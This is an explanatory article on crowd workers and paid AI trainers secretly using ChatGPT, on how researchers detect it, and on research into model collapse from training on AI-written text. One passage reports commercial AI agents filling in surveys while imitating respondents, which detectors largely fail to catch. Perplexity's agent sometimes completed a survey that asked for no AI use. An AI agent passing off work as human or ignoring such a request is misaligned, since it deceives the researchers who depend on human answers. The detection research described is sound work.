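# Melissa Heikkilä on AI's data workers, and the finding that crowd workers use ChatGPT

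## Who reported the study, and what Heikkilä was writing at the time

Three researchers at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to write text summaries. In June 2023 the researchers estimated that the workers had used a large language model to produce between 33% and 46% of the summaries. Companies that train AI models also buy human writing and judgement on this marketplace.

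Rhiannon Williams, not Melissa Heikkilä, wrote MIT Technology Review's article on the finding that crowd workers use ChatGPT. Heikkilä was the magazine's senior AI reporter at the time and had already covered the two subjects that the finding connects. In December 2022 she wrote about AI models that learn from AI-written text, and in June 2023 she wrote about the hidden labour behind AI models.

Heikkilä wrote about AI policy and politics at POLITICO before she joined MIT Technology Review in May 2022, according to the magazine's short biography of her, *Melissa Heikkilä*. At the magazine she wrote The Algorithm, a weekly newsletter on AI. The Financial Times then hired her as its AI correspondent, to start on 27 January 2025, according to *Financial Times hires Heikkilä as AI correspondent* on the trade site Talking Biz News.

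### Crowd work

In crowd work, a buyer splits a large job into many small tasks and posts them on an online platform, each at a fixed price. Crowd workers choose the tasks they want and get paid for them, usually without an employment contract. Much of the work is repetitive. Platforms include Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Prolific and Upwork, and *The Very Human Labor That Powers Artificial Intelligence* in The Nation also lists Fiverr and Clickworker.

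Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called MTurk "artificial artificial intelligence". A buyer, whom the platform calls a requester, submits a request by computer and gets back an answer as if from a machine, but a person has done the work. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) added a third "artificial" in the title of the preprint with the EPFL estimate, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. The extra word fits the case in which that person passes the request to a machine without saying so.

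Requesters use MTurk for tasks that computers do badly, or did until recently. Workers label images, transcribe speech, rate advertisements and answer survey questions. Computer scientists have built very large image collections this way, and psychologists and other social scientists use the same workers as experimental subjects. A good deal of science therefore depends on the assumption that a person is doing the tasks.

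Nearly all of the tasks pay very little. In Bloomberg's *Ghost in the Machine Shouldn’t Be AI* (2023), a column on the EPFL estimate, Sherry Stanley, who worked on MTurk for more than seven years, recalled requesters who offered 50 cents for three paragraphs of writing. At a flat rate, workers who finish faster earn more per hour. A worker who writes those three paragraphs in ten minutes makes $3 an hour, and one who writes them in a minute makes $30. Bloomberg gave roughly this range for workers who use specialised software to speed up their tasks. ChatGPT can serve the same purpose, but the columnist distinguished it from the older software because it does the work rather than streamlining it.

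### What people add to an AI model's training

Data annotation means labelling, rating or writing the material used to train or test an AI model. Labelling is the most familiar form. Josh Dzieza (2023), in a joint report for New York Magazine and The Verge, described a graduate in Nairobi he called Joe, who labelled video for self-driving cars. Joe had to mark every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian in each frame, from every camera angle. A clip of several seconds took him eight hours and earned him about $10.

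Crowd workers do some of this work, and outsourcing companies with their own staff do much of the rest. The people who build AI systems may not know which group did the work. The Nation describes a technologist named Sinders who asked where the data sets behind AI systems came from. Many of her coworkers didn't understand why she was asking, since their job was just to build the system. Her search eventually led her to the crowd-work platforms.

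For an LLM, this paid work comes late in training. First, a company gathers an enormous amount of text from the web, and the model learns to predict how each passage continues. People did not write this text to train models, and it includes personal data and copyrighted works. In *We are all AI’s free data workers*, Heikkilä (2023) treated the people who put it online as unwitting, unpaid contributors. A model with only this training writes fluently but is not yet much of an assistant. When given a question, it may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

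The second stage uses much smaller sets of text that paid workers write or rate. Some write examples of what a helpful assistant would say, and others grade the model's own attempts. Companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI hired thousands of workers to do these two jobs for ChatGPT, according to a magazine report excerpted on the website beSpacific.

The grading is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that human raters prefer. The model produces two or more answers to the same question, and a rater marks the best one. A separate model learns from many such choices to predict which answers raters will like. The developers then gradually adjust the LLM so that its answers score higher on that prediction. Heikkilä described the raters a little more loosely, as people who decide whether a response stays in the model's database, but the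 usual procedure keeps no list of approved answers. The ratings change the numbers inside the model, which also changes how it answers questions that no rater saw.

AI-written text can get into either stage. It builds up on the web as people publish what chatbots produce, and companies that scrape the web collect it along with everything else. It can also turn up in paid work that a buyer ordered because people were supposed to write it. The quantities there are far smaller, but companies use these sets to teach chatbots how to behave. If a worker asks ChatGPT to write the example answers, the buyer pays for a person's writing but ends up training its own model on ChatGPT's habits.

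Veselovsky and colleagues worried about testing LLMs as well as training them. To find out how well an LLM does a task, researchers compare its output with answers from people, which they call the human gold standard. If those people used an LLM, the researchers are unknowingly comparing LLM output with other LLM output. They could also have prompted the LLM themselves, probably for less money.

### June 2023

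Heikkilä sent her newsletter on data workers on Monday 12 June 2023. The EPFL preprint is dated the following day, so the newsletter could not have drawn on it. The MTurk workers had written their summaries around 1 June, while Heikkilä was reporting on pay and working conditions in the same kind of work.

A week later, on 19 June, Heikkilä (2023) told readers in *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* that she would be offline until 3 July. The rest of that issue is about whether AI could cause human extinction and whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. She does not mention the EPFL study.

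Other journalists wrote about data work in the days that followed. Dzieza's long report appeared on 20 June, and Fortune published Meyer's (2023) *A.I.’s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it* on 21 June. Williams's article was out by 22 June, when a reader quoted its opening on the technology forum Slashdot, in *The People Paid To Train AI Are Outsourcing Their Work To AI*. Williams put a short version at the top of The Download, the magazine's daily newsletter, on 23 June, and the Bloomberg column followed on 25 June.

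MIT Technology Review covered the study while Heikkilä, its senior AI reporter, was away. Her absence may be why Williams took the story, although Williams wrote about all kinds of technology for The Download and might well have covered it anyway. Below the 23 June item, Williams directed readers who wanted to know what happens when AI learns from AI to an earlier piece by Heikkilä, about AI-made spam and scams filling the internet. Because Heikkilä's name appears directly below the study, it is easy to mistakenly credit her with the report.

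Heikkilä returned to data workers twice in July, in brief items recommending other outlets' reporting. On 17 July, *Want agency in the AI age?* (Heikkilä, 2023) listed three new stories on annotators, from Rest of the World, Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal. On 31 July, *These new tools to help protect our pictures from AI* (Heikkilä, 2023) recommended a Time article on Karya, an Indian nonprofit that pays annotators many times the country's average. She did not mention the EPFL study in either issue.

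### What Williams reported

Companies pay gig workers on platforms such as MTurk to solve CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots), label data and annotate text, then feed the results to AI models. In the passage Slashdot reproduced, Williams wrote that these workers earn little and often have to complete many tasks very quickly, so it was no wonder that some might turn to ChatGPT to earn more.

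This motive is plausible, and the EPFL researchers assumed much the same one when they wrote about workers' financial incentives, but it is still an inference. The researchers examined the finished texts and a log of keystrokes, which do not show why a worker used a chatbot. Some workers may have wanted to earn more per hour, while others may have found a medical abstract hard to follow or had trouble writing in English.

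Williams (2023), in *The people paid to train AI are outsourcing their work… to AI*, gave the estimate as a share of workers, while the preprint gives it mainly as a share of summaries. The difference hardly matters here because almost every worker submitted only one summary.

The headline goes further than the study. The 44 people in the study were summarising medical papers for a research project, not producing training data for a company's chatbot. The marketplace connects them with "the people paid to train AI" because it sells both kinds of work, often to the same sort of buyer. Veselovsky and colleagues also generalised beyond their study, but with limits. They expected the problem to reach any writing task whose instructions a worker can paste unchanged into a chatbot, and they were unsure about tasks that are difficult for LLMs. Williams is more careful in her opening sentence than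 in her headline, writing that people who train AI "may be" outsourcing the work.

Williams then turned to the consequences for AI itself, with the help of the computer scientist Ilia Shumailov. He had no part in the study, but the EPFL researchers cite his 2023 paper on models trained on generated data. Shumailov's concern was that a model trained on another model's mistakes can absorb and amplify them, and that their origin becomes harder to find each time this happens. Suppose a chatbot gets a drug dose wrong in a summary, and a worker submits it without reading it. A company trains a model on the summary, and the new model repeats the dose to its users, some of whom publish it. Anyone who later notices the wrong figure will find it in many places, none of them obviously the source. This depends on nobody checking the summary, and a careful buyer would check at least some of the summaries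 it receives.

Robert West, the senior member of the EPFL team, was calmer about the future of the platforms, telling Williams that crowdsourcing would change but not end. The preprint suggests that workers might write less from scratch and instead judge where a model's output succeeds and fails. That would keep people in the process where their judgement is most useful. But workers paid a few cents to check a chatbot's answer could still be tempted to have another chatbot do it.

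The last point in Williams's article is therefore important: new ways are needed to tell whether data comes from a person or a machine. The tools of the time were weak. OpenAI's own detector recognised only 26% of LLM-written texts, a figure that Veselovsky and colleagues quoted in June. Heikkilä told her readers that by the end of July OpenAI had shut the detector down because it made too many errors. In the same issue she wrote that leading AI companies had made a voluntary pledge to the White House to develop ways of detecting AI-generated content, but had not promised to use them.

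## How the EPFL researchers measured ChatGPT use

General-purpose detectors were too weak for the job, so Veselovsky and colleagues chose a task for which they already had answers that were certainly human, because they were collected before ChatGPT existed. Two of them, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West, had run the task on MTurk with Kristina Gligoric for a 2019 study of the "telephone effect", in which a message loses detail or changes as it passes from person to person. Workers summarised a medical abstract, other workers shortened those summaries, and so on for several rounds.

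In 2023 the researchers ran only the first round. They used the same 16 abstracts from the New England Journal of Medicine, four each on vaccination, breast cancer, cardiovascular disease and nutrition. Each worker read an abstract of about 2,000 characters and wrote a summary of about 100 words for $1. The researchers guessed this would take four minutes, which works out at $15 an hour. They received 48 summaries from 44 workers and had 46 left after removing duplicates. A script on the page recorded what the workers typed, copied and pasted.

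The task was a good test of ChatGPT use because it is laborious for a person and easy for a chatbot. It also needs human responses, since a study of how people pass on information is worthless if a chatbot writes the answers.

### Building a detector for one task

The researchers first tested GPTZero, a commercial detector, on ten summaries they had generated with ChatGPT. It recognised only six, so they trained their own classifier, which estimates how likely a text is to have come from an LLM. The classifier only had to work on summaries of these 16 abstracts, which is much easier than detecting AI text in general.

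The researchers trained their classifier on text known to come from humans or from ChatGPT. The human examples were the 16 abstracts and 128 summaries from the 2019 study. For the AI examples, ChatGPT wrote 20 summaries of each abstract, 320 in all, half of them at a setting that makes the wording more varied. The researchers prompted ChatGPT with the instructions given to the workers. They suspected that many workers had done the same, because the log showed workers copying those instructions.

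They then tested the classifier on examples they had kept out of the training, and it labelled 99% of them correctly. In a harder test, they withheld every text about four of the abstracts, so that the classifier could not rely on knowing how ChatGPT tends to summarise, say, a particular vaccine study. It still got 97% right, so ChatGPT evidently had a recognisable style in these summaries, whatever the subject.

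These scores are for texts whose origin the researchers knew. The workers' summaries may have been less clear-cut, since a worker could edit ChatGPT's answer, combine it with their own sentences or use a different chatbot. The test contained no such mixed texts, so the classifier may have been less accurate on the workers' summaries than the 99% score suggests.

### Where 33% and 46% come from

The classifier estimates the probability that each summary is AI-written, and the researchers counted those that scored above a cutoff. They counted 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) with a cutoff of 50%, and 15 (33%) with a cutoff of 98%. The published range of 33% to 46% is due to the six ambiguous summaries that scored between the two cutoffs.

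The range therefore doesn't include the uncertainty from having so few summaries. The researchers reported that uncertainty separately, as 95% confidence intervals of 31% to 61% for the higher estimate and 20% to 45% for the lower one.

Even those intervals assume that the classifier labelled every summary correctly. Suppose instead that it caught 98% of AI summaries but also wrongly flagged 10% of human ones. In a batch of 100 summaries with 40 from ChatGPT, it would flag 39 of the 40, plus 6 of the 60 human ones. That makes 45, almost exactly what the researchers saw. The general formula is

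true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

which gives (0.457 − 0.10) ÷ (0.98 − 0.10), or just over 40%. The 10% is only an illustration. At the error rates in the researchers' own tests, the correction would hardly change the estimate.

The keystroke log provided a separate check on the classifier, which did not use that data. Workers had pasted something into 41 of the 46 summaries. They had typed the other five entirely on the page, and the classifier, using the stricter cutoff, labelled all five as human. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a classifier that wrongly flagged one human text in ten would still label all five as human 59% of the time.

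Pasting alone does not show that a worker used ChatGPT, because some workers pasted in difficult phrases, or the whole abstract, and then rearranged them. The researchers therefore measured the longest passage that each pasted summary shared with its abstract. In 13 summaries, this passage was less than a tenth as long as the abstract, and the classifier had labelled 10 of those 13 as AI-written. A chatbot is the most likely source of pasted text that did not come from the abstract. But a worker who wrote the summary in a word processor would also have pasted it in, which may explain some of the three that the classifier did not label as AI-written.

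### What the estimate covers

The preprint covers one task on one platform at one time, and its authors called it work in progress. The figure might have been much lower if the task had asked for a personal memory or a judgement that is hard for LLMs.

The instructions told workers that the researchers expected high-quality summaries and would inspect some by hand, but did not mention AI. A worker could reasonably have treated ChatGPT as one more tool. The estimate therefore reflects chatbot use when nobody had asked workers to avoid it, and it cannot show how many would have broken a rule against it.

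The estimate is also hard to apply to AI training. Writing example answers is fairly similar to writing summaries, but raters in RLHF only choose between answers. Their choices contain no text to classify, so this method could not detect a rater who had asked ChatGPT which answer to pick.

### The follow-up on Prolific

The team soon repeated the task on Prolific, a platform designed for academic research, with colleagues from Prolific and Microsoft Research. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) reported in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* that about a third of workers had used an LLM. They had trained a new classifier on more examples, including summaries by GPT-4, and used it to estimate the percentage in three ways. Counting at a 50% cutoff gave 33.3%, averaging the probabilities gave 35.2%, and correcting the count for the classifier's known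 errors gave 35.4%. The preprint gives the number of workers as 168, and the main text of the journal version gives 161.

This estimate is firmer than the first. The sample was more than three times as large, and the simple count had an interval of 26% to 40%. GPTZero, which had done badly in June, flagged 28.5% of the same summaries. The pasting records also support the estimate, since the classifier flagged 55% of the summaries in which workers had pasted text and only 9% of the others.

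Later in July the researchers tested whether they could reduce LLM use. They randomly divided 720 workers into nine groups. A third of the workers got no special request, a third got an indirect request to summarise the abstract in their own words, and a third were told directly not to use ChatGPT or other AI and warned that the researchers would be monitoring them. Within each third, some workers saw the abstract as ordinary text, some saw it as an image they could not copy, and some had copying and pasting disabled. The table gives the classifier's estimate of LLM use in each group.

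| | Ordinary text | Text as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct instruction | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

On average across the table, the direct instruction lowered LLM use by about 6 percentage points, the image by nearly 8 and the block on pasting by 7. The indirect request lowered it by about 2 points, which could easily be due to chance. A direct instruction combined with either obstacle cut use by more than 40%, but roughly one worker in six still used an LLM.

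Afterwards the researchers asked the workers whether they had used AI, and promised to pay them regardless of their answer. Among workers who had been neither asked to avoid AI nor hindered from using it, 15.8% said yes. Among those who had only been told not to use AI, 3.0% said yes, although the classifier's estimate for that group was 24.0%. The instruction seems to have affected whether people admitted using AI far more than whether they used it. The researchers also identified 31 workers who had almost certainly used ChatGPT, based on impossibly fast completion times or a pattern of blank lines that ChatGPT's website adds to copied text. Only 11 of them admitted it. Surveys that ask people about their AI use are therefore likely to undercount it.

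The summaries that the classifier labelled as AI-written were more alike than those it labelled as human, scoring 45.6% against 27.1% on a measure of how much wording two summaries of the same abstract share. They were also better in one respect, keeping 40% of the abstracts' key terms, such as who took part and what the treatment was, against 31% for the human ones. A buyer who only wants a good summary might prefer them, but a researcher paying to learn how differently people write or think would lose that variation.

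Preventing LLM use did not measurably restore that variety, and workers who received the direct instruction kept fewer of the key terms. The researchers suspected that these workers avoided reusing the abstract's phrases. If so, the warning about monitoring for AI use also discouraged a harmless way of keeping the important details.

### Crowd workers and survey takers since 2023

More recent estimates vary widely, and the platform seems to matter a great deal. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk of using an LLM. Both groups were in the United States and had approval rates above 98% for earlier work.

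Xu and Malkin suspected participants of using AI if they copied the survey's text and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, pasted something for every open-ended question, or said that they had used AI. They did not use a text classifier. These are good clues, but they can't be checked because nobody knows who actually used AI. Some MTurk participants may have said they did because they were clicking at random. Two fifths of the MTurk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together or were one person with several accounts, so the 83.7% is better read as a share of submissions than of people.

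Comparing these figures with those from 2023 is not a reliable way to tell whether LLM use has fallen sharply on Prolific and doubled on MTurk, because the two teams set different tasks and counted in different ways. An opinion about drones is easier to write unaided than a summary of a medical trial. The 2025 gap between the platforms is more trustworthy because the survey and the method were the same on both.

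Xu and Malkin also tried to discourage LLM use. When they asked 50 Prolific participants to avoid AI, they suspected none of using it. They had suspected only four of the original 50, so the difference could be chance. On MTurk they disabled pasting, but estimated that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used an LLM. Another 29.4% of the responses were useless for other reasons, such as answering a question about data policy with "traffic jam".

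The amount of AI text a researcher finds also depends on the detector. In *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025), Zhang, Katoh and Pei asked several OpenAI models to pick out AI-written answers in seven surveys. Four surveys dated from 2021, before ChatGPT, so any answer flagged in them was almost certainly a false alarm. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 6% of answers in these older surveys, on average, and 31% in the three surveys from 2023 and 2024. The more capable GPT-4 and GPT-4o flagged over 40% of the older answers, so they would be useless for this purpose.

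If the 6% false alarm rate also held for the newer surveys, then by the earlier formula at least 26% of their answers were AI-written. But the rate varied between surveys, and at the highest rate, 14%, the minimum falls to about 19%. Zhang and colleagues also compared each answer with answers that LLMs had written to the same question. At its strictest setting, this method flagged only about 2% of the newer answers. That figure is surely too low, because the method finds little besides near-copies, but it shows that two reasonable methods can give very different estimates from the same data.

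Other figures depend on what people report or notice. Xu and Malkin cite a survey by a different group, also led by a Zhang, in which 34% of participants said they had used an LLM for open-ended questions. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, nine of whom said they had used generative AI to fill in the survey. Of the 100 respondents who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed LLM use. Because this is a share of researchers, it doesn't show how many workers used LLMs. Researchers who had run into the problem were also more likely to respond.

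The 44 researchers mostly relied on their own judgement. Only five had used detection software, while 28 had looked for a typical AI writing style and 28 for unusually fast work. Speed is a doubtful clue. In the 2023 Prolific experiment, people who admitted using an LLM finished about a fifth faster, but in Xu and Malkin's survey the suspected users were, if anything, slower, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six for the others.

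Detection also gets harder as people use AI in less obvious ways. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) tested six detectors on human answers from before ChatGPT and on AI versions of them. They scored each detector by how often it would rank a random AI response above a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When an LLM wrote the whole answer from the question alone, the best detector for each survey scored between 0.79 and 0.93. When an LLM only polished a person's answer, no detector scored above 0.74. When an AI agent filled in a whole survey while imitating a particular respondent, most scores were close to 0.5.

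Wang and colleagues did better by looking at each respondent's answers together. Agents tended to answer optional questions that people skip, and their answers were more even in length. A simple method based on patterns like these raised the average score for agents from 0.61 to 0.75. However, if the method were set to wrongly flag 5% of honest respondents, it would catch only 28% of the agents.

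Xu and Malkin believe that none of their participants used an agent in 2025. In February 2026, they tried three commercial agents on the survey. Google's Gemini refused to fill it in every time. Anthropic's Claude often completed the ordinary version but refused whenever the survey included a request not to use AI. Perplexity's agent sometimes completed even that version. When asked about AI use, Claude and Perplexity's agent nearly always disclosed it. Xu and Malkin did not test whether an agent would lie about this if a crowd worker told it to.

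### People paid to train AI

The evidence about professional AI trainers, by contrast, comes from internal documents and interviews, which show that some trainers submit AI-written work but not how many do.

The clearest documented case comes from the data company Scale AI. According to Futurism, the magazine Inc. obtained internal documents about Bulba Experts, a Scale AI programme that was supposed to have specialists train Google's AI. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded it with material described in the documents as spam, including gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes". Many of the spammers were paid anyway. The documents show that AI-written text was submitted to a commercial training project during the same months as the EPFL study, which the study could not show. They do not show how much of the spam came from a chatbot, or how much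 of it reached a Google model.

A separate dispute about Scale AI is easy to confuse with this one. Windows Central's *To catch up with ChatGPT, Google reportedly cribbed OpenAI's homework* describes contractors who compared answers from Bard, Google's chatbot, with ChatGPT's and could earn a 15% bonus for a better answer. Scale AI denied using ChatGPT's responses to train any model and called the work standard side-by-side evaluation. The company had given these contractors ChatGPT's answers, whereas workers in Bulba Experts submitted chatbot text that it had not asked for.

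Reports from 2026 suggest that the practice continued. In *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI*, an article on the Albanian site Geek Room, Benja (2026) summarised a New Scientist investigation in which people paid to train advanced models admitted using chatbots for their tasks, against company rules. In September, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* on contractors who rate and criticise ChatGPT's answers. Two said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands, though this is only an impression. Another contractor admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

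Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train AI. Mercor told Cox that its contracts forbid using LLMs to complete projects and that it removes anyone it confirms has done so. These two contractors were therefore breaking an explicit rule, unlike the MTurk workers in 2023.

Cox also obtained instructions for the people who check other contractors' work on OpenAI projects. Checkers may not use GPTZero or any other AI detector, on the grounds that such tools are unreliable. Instead, they look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, and must judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue. The academic researchers use a similar method with the same weakness, which is that a trainer who edits the chatbot's answer and waits a few minutes before submitting it may well avoid detection.

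## What happens when AI is trained on AI-written text

Six months before the EPFL study, Heikkilä wrote about another way AI-written text can get into training data. Her December 2022 newsletter, "How AI-generated text is poisoning the internet", was about the web pages that companies collect to train LLMs, rather than writing they pay for. ChatGPT was then a few weeks old. More than a million people had already used it, according to MIT Technology Review's *How to spot AI-generated text* (2022), her companion story on detection.

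Heikkilä described a loop in which LLMs learn from web text, including the false and malicious things people have written there, and repeat some of the falsehoods as fact. People publish the output, and companies then collect it with other web text to train bigger, more convincing models. She expected web text to become more polluted with every round.

Daphne Ippolito, a research scientist at Google Brain, told Heikkilä that good training data guaranteed to be free of AI text would become increasingly hard to find. Ippolito wondered whether companies needed to train on the whole internet or could filter it for high-quality text. Heikkilä also hoped for better detection tools and more alert readers. Ippolito's research had shown that people get better at spotting AI text with practice. She advised looking for typos and slang as signs of a human writer, and for very common words and small factual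 errors as signs of a machine.

These signs are easy to fake, since anyone can ask a chatbot for typos. Filtering for quality doesn't require knowing who wrote a text, but a text that is fluent and false may well pass the filter.

Heikkilä's loop raises two worries. One is that a model passes its falsehoods on to the next, which takes only one careless round of training. The other, which most of the research has studied, is that the damage grows with each round.

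### Model collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) called this growing damage model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. The paper appeared in Nature a year after the preprint that the EPFL researchers cited. A model first loses rare cases (early collapse) and later loses most of its variety (late collapse), when its output no longer looks much like the original data.

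Rare cases can disappear by chance alone. Suppose one text in 500 mentions a disease, and a model reproduces that proportion perfectly. A batch of 1,000 texts from the model will contain two mentions on average, but about 13.5% of such batches will contain none. A new model trained only on one of those batches will have no examples of the disease, and neither will any later model trained only on its output.

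Repeated sampling from a bell curve shows how variety shrinks. A bell curve has a mean, which is its centre, and a variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. A researcher could take 100 measurements from a curve with a variance of 1, use them to estimate the mean and variance, draw 100 new measurements from the estimated curve, and repeat the process.

The standard maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance uses distances from the sample's own mean. These are slightly too short, because the sample's mean is always at least as close to the sample, on this measure, as the true mean. With n measurements the estimate is on average (n − 1)/n of the true variance, a familiar bias that Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, also derive. With 100 measurements, the curve loses 1% of its variance per generation:

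expected variance after k generations = 0.99^k

The expected variance is about 0.90 after ten generations and 0.37 after 100.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the bias, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still eventually goes to zero with this corrected estimate. This happens because random changes multiply. If the variance rises by 10% and then falls by 10%, it ends up at 99% of where it started. The variance shrinks in most runs, while a few runs with a very large variance keep the average up.

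*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for looking at single runs, since a developer trains one sequence of models and doesn't have hundreds to average over. In the uncorrected example, the variance in a typical run is about 0.13 after 100 generations, well below the average of 0.37 across runs.

The example is dramatic because it uses only 100 measurements. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, showed that the number of generations before the variety disappears grows roughly in proportion to the sample size. They also calculated that, when each model learns only how often every word occurs, a word that occurs 100 times in the original text has at least a 63% chance of surviving 100 generations, and one that occurs 1,000 times is almost certain to survive. LLMs learn from trillions of words, so chance alone is unlikely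 to eliminate common words and ideas.

Real models also make mistakes that more data does not fix, because they are not flexible enough or their training is imperfect. Shumailov and colleagues therefore tested a small LLM from Meta called OPT-125m. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles and had it write a continuation of every passage, producing an artificial data set as large as the original. They then trained the next model on that data set, and continued this way for nine generations.

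The researchers measured the damage by perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting real text. The model trained on the real articles scored 34. When later rounds included no original articles, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the articles in every round, the increase was minor. In one example of collapse, the ninth-generation model responded to a passage about medieval church towers by listing jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

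The models in this test generated text by searching for highly probable continuations, which favours common wording from the start. That may have made the collapse faster than it would have been with the more varied text that chatbots normally produce.

### Adding AI text instead of replacing human text

The harsher version of the experiment discarded the original text after the first round. But old web pages mostly stay up when new ones appear, and companies can keep the data they collected earlier. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, therefore compared two procedures, one in which each model's output replaced the previous data and one in which it was added to all the earlier data.

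They explained their results with linear regression, a simple method that fits a straight-line relationship to data. The researchers Elvis Dohmatob, Yunzhen Feng and Julia Kempe had already proved the formula for replacement, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues extended the argument to accumulation. If E is the error of the first model, the error of the nth model is

with replacement: E × n

with accumulation: E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

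The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 generations, replacement has multiplied the error by 100 and accumulation by 1.63. Accumulation limits the error because each new batch is a smaller share of the data. The tenth batch, for example, makes up a tenth of the data when it arrives, so its random errors have a tenth of their full effect on the model and a hundredth of their full effect on the squared error.

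Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in small language models trained on children's stories. Performance got worse when they replaced the stories with synthetic text, and stayed level or improved when they added synthetic text to the stories. It also got worse when they replaced the stories with growing amounts of synthetic text, so having more data does not alone explain why adding text worked better.

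The results for pictures of faces were less reassuring. Accumulation greatly slowed the damage, but the error still rose, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories in the language test, so that test did not show what happens to the full variety of human writing.

Turgeman and Tirer studied a situation more like the web, where each new batch contains some fresh human data and nobody knows which items are human. In their bell-curve model, the estimates eventually reach the true values if any fixed share of each batch is real, however small. But once more than half of each batch is synthetic, learning slows, and becomes extremely slow as the real share approaches zero. Detecting AI text would therefore still be useful, as Heikkilä hoped, even if models can avoid collapse without it.

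### The dispute over small amounts

Limiting the damage is not the same as preventing it. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, asked what happens in a single round of training when a fixed share of the data is synthetic. For linear regression with plenty of data, they found that

error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

Here n is the number of training examples, d is the number of quantities to learn, σ² is the random noise in the data, p is the share of synthetic data, and c² measures how far the pattern in the synthetic data differs from the real one. More examples shrink the first term because random mistakes average out, but they don't shrink the second. The model therefore eventually stops improving, even with more data of the same mixture.

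Dohmatob and colleagues rightly stress that this effect can occur when as little as 1% of the training data is synthetic, but its size depends heavily on that share. The formula squares the share, p, so the lower limit on the error is 1,600 times smaller at 1% than at 40%, for synthetic data of the same quality. At 1%, it may be too small to matter unless the synthetic data is very bad or the developer needs extreme accuracy.

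In their tests on images of handwritten digits, improvement leveled off as predicted. In their language test, synthetic stories slowed improvement, but it had not yet leveled off, though the researchers expected it to later. They too used AI-written stories as the "real" text. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) follows up on this work and finds that synthetic data can also help a model learn.

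Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that errors need not grow without limit over many generations, which is compatible with Dohmatob and colleagues' finding that a model can be permanently worse than one trained on real data alone. Whether such a lasting decline counts as collapse depends on the definition.

In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. In one case, researchers had reported that an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They considered this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer was one of Gerstgrasser's co-authors, so *Position* is not a neutral review, but its account of this disagreement is convincing.

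Schaeffer and colleagues think a catastrophic decline is unlikely because developers keep old data, add new data and get better at filtering. They expect models to lose some rare data, though they can't say how much or how quickly. This loss may hardly affect an average score but still matter a great deal to people whose dialect or circumstances are uncommon.

### Developers who use synthetic data on purpose

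Developers now deliberately use large amounts of AI-written text. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens (words or pieces of words) made for an open model, about 6.5 trillion of which came from rephrasing web text. The data company DatologyAI chose the original texts and rewrote them in various ways.

Rephrasing can get more out of limited human text. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), researchers gave small models only a tenth of the text usually recommended for their size. Synthetic text based on that text was worth 5.2 times as much unique data as repeating the original. The largest model had 2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

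Other synthetic text does less well. *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* (2024) reports that models' scores gradually fell as the synthetic share of their training text rose. In one test, a small model averaged 33.6 on six tasks when a quarter of its training text was synthetic and 32.7 when all of it was. That loss is small and far from collapse, but the test covered only one round of training.

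Developers disagree about how carefully they need to check this material. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), which shares several authors with *Strong Model Collapse*, argues that selecting the good examples can prevent collapse. For example, developers can run AI-written code and discard whatever fails.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, takes nearly the opposite view. The developers trained the models on about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, most of them unverified. They did not check mathematical answers or run the code, because a solution with a wrong answer can still contain thousands of words of valid reasoning. They worried more about repetitive text, and removed unfinished passages and endless loops.

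They treat the wrong answers as ordinary noise, which assumes that the mistakes fall mainly under the first term of the earlier formula and average out. If the model that wrote the solutions keeps making the same mistake, more data will not remove it.

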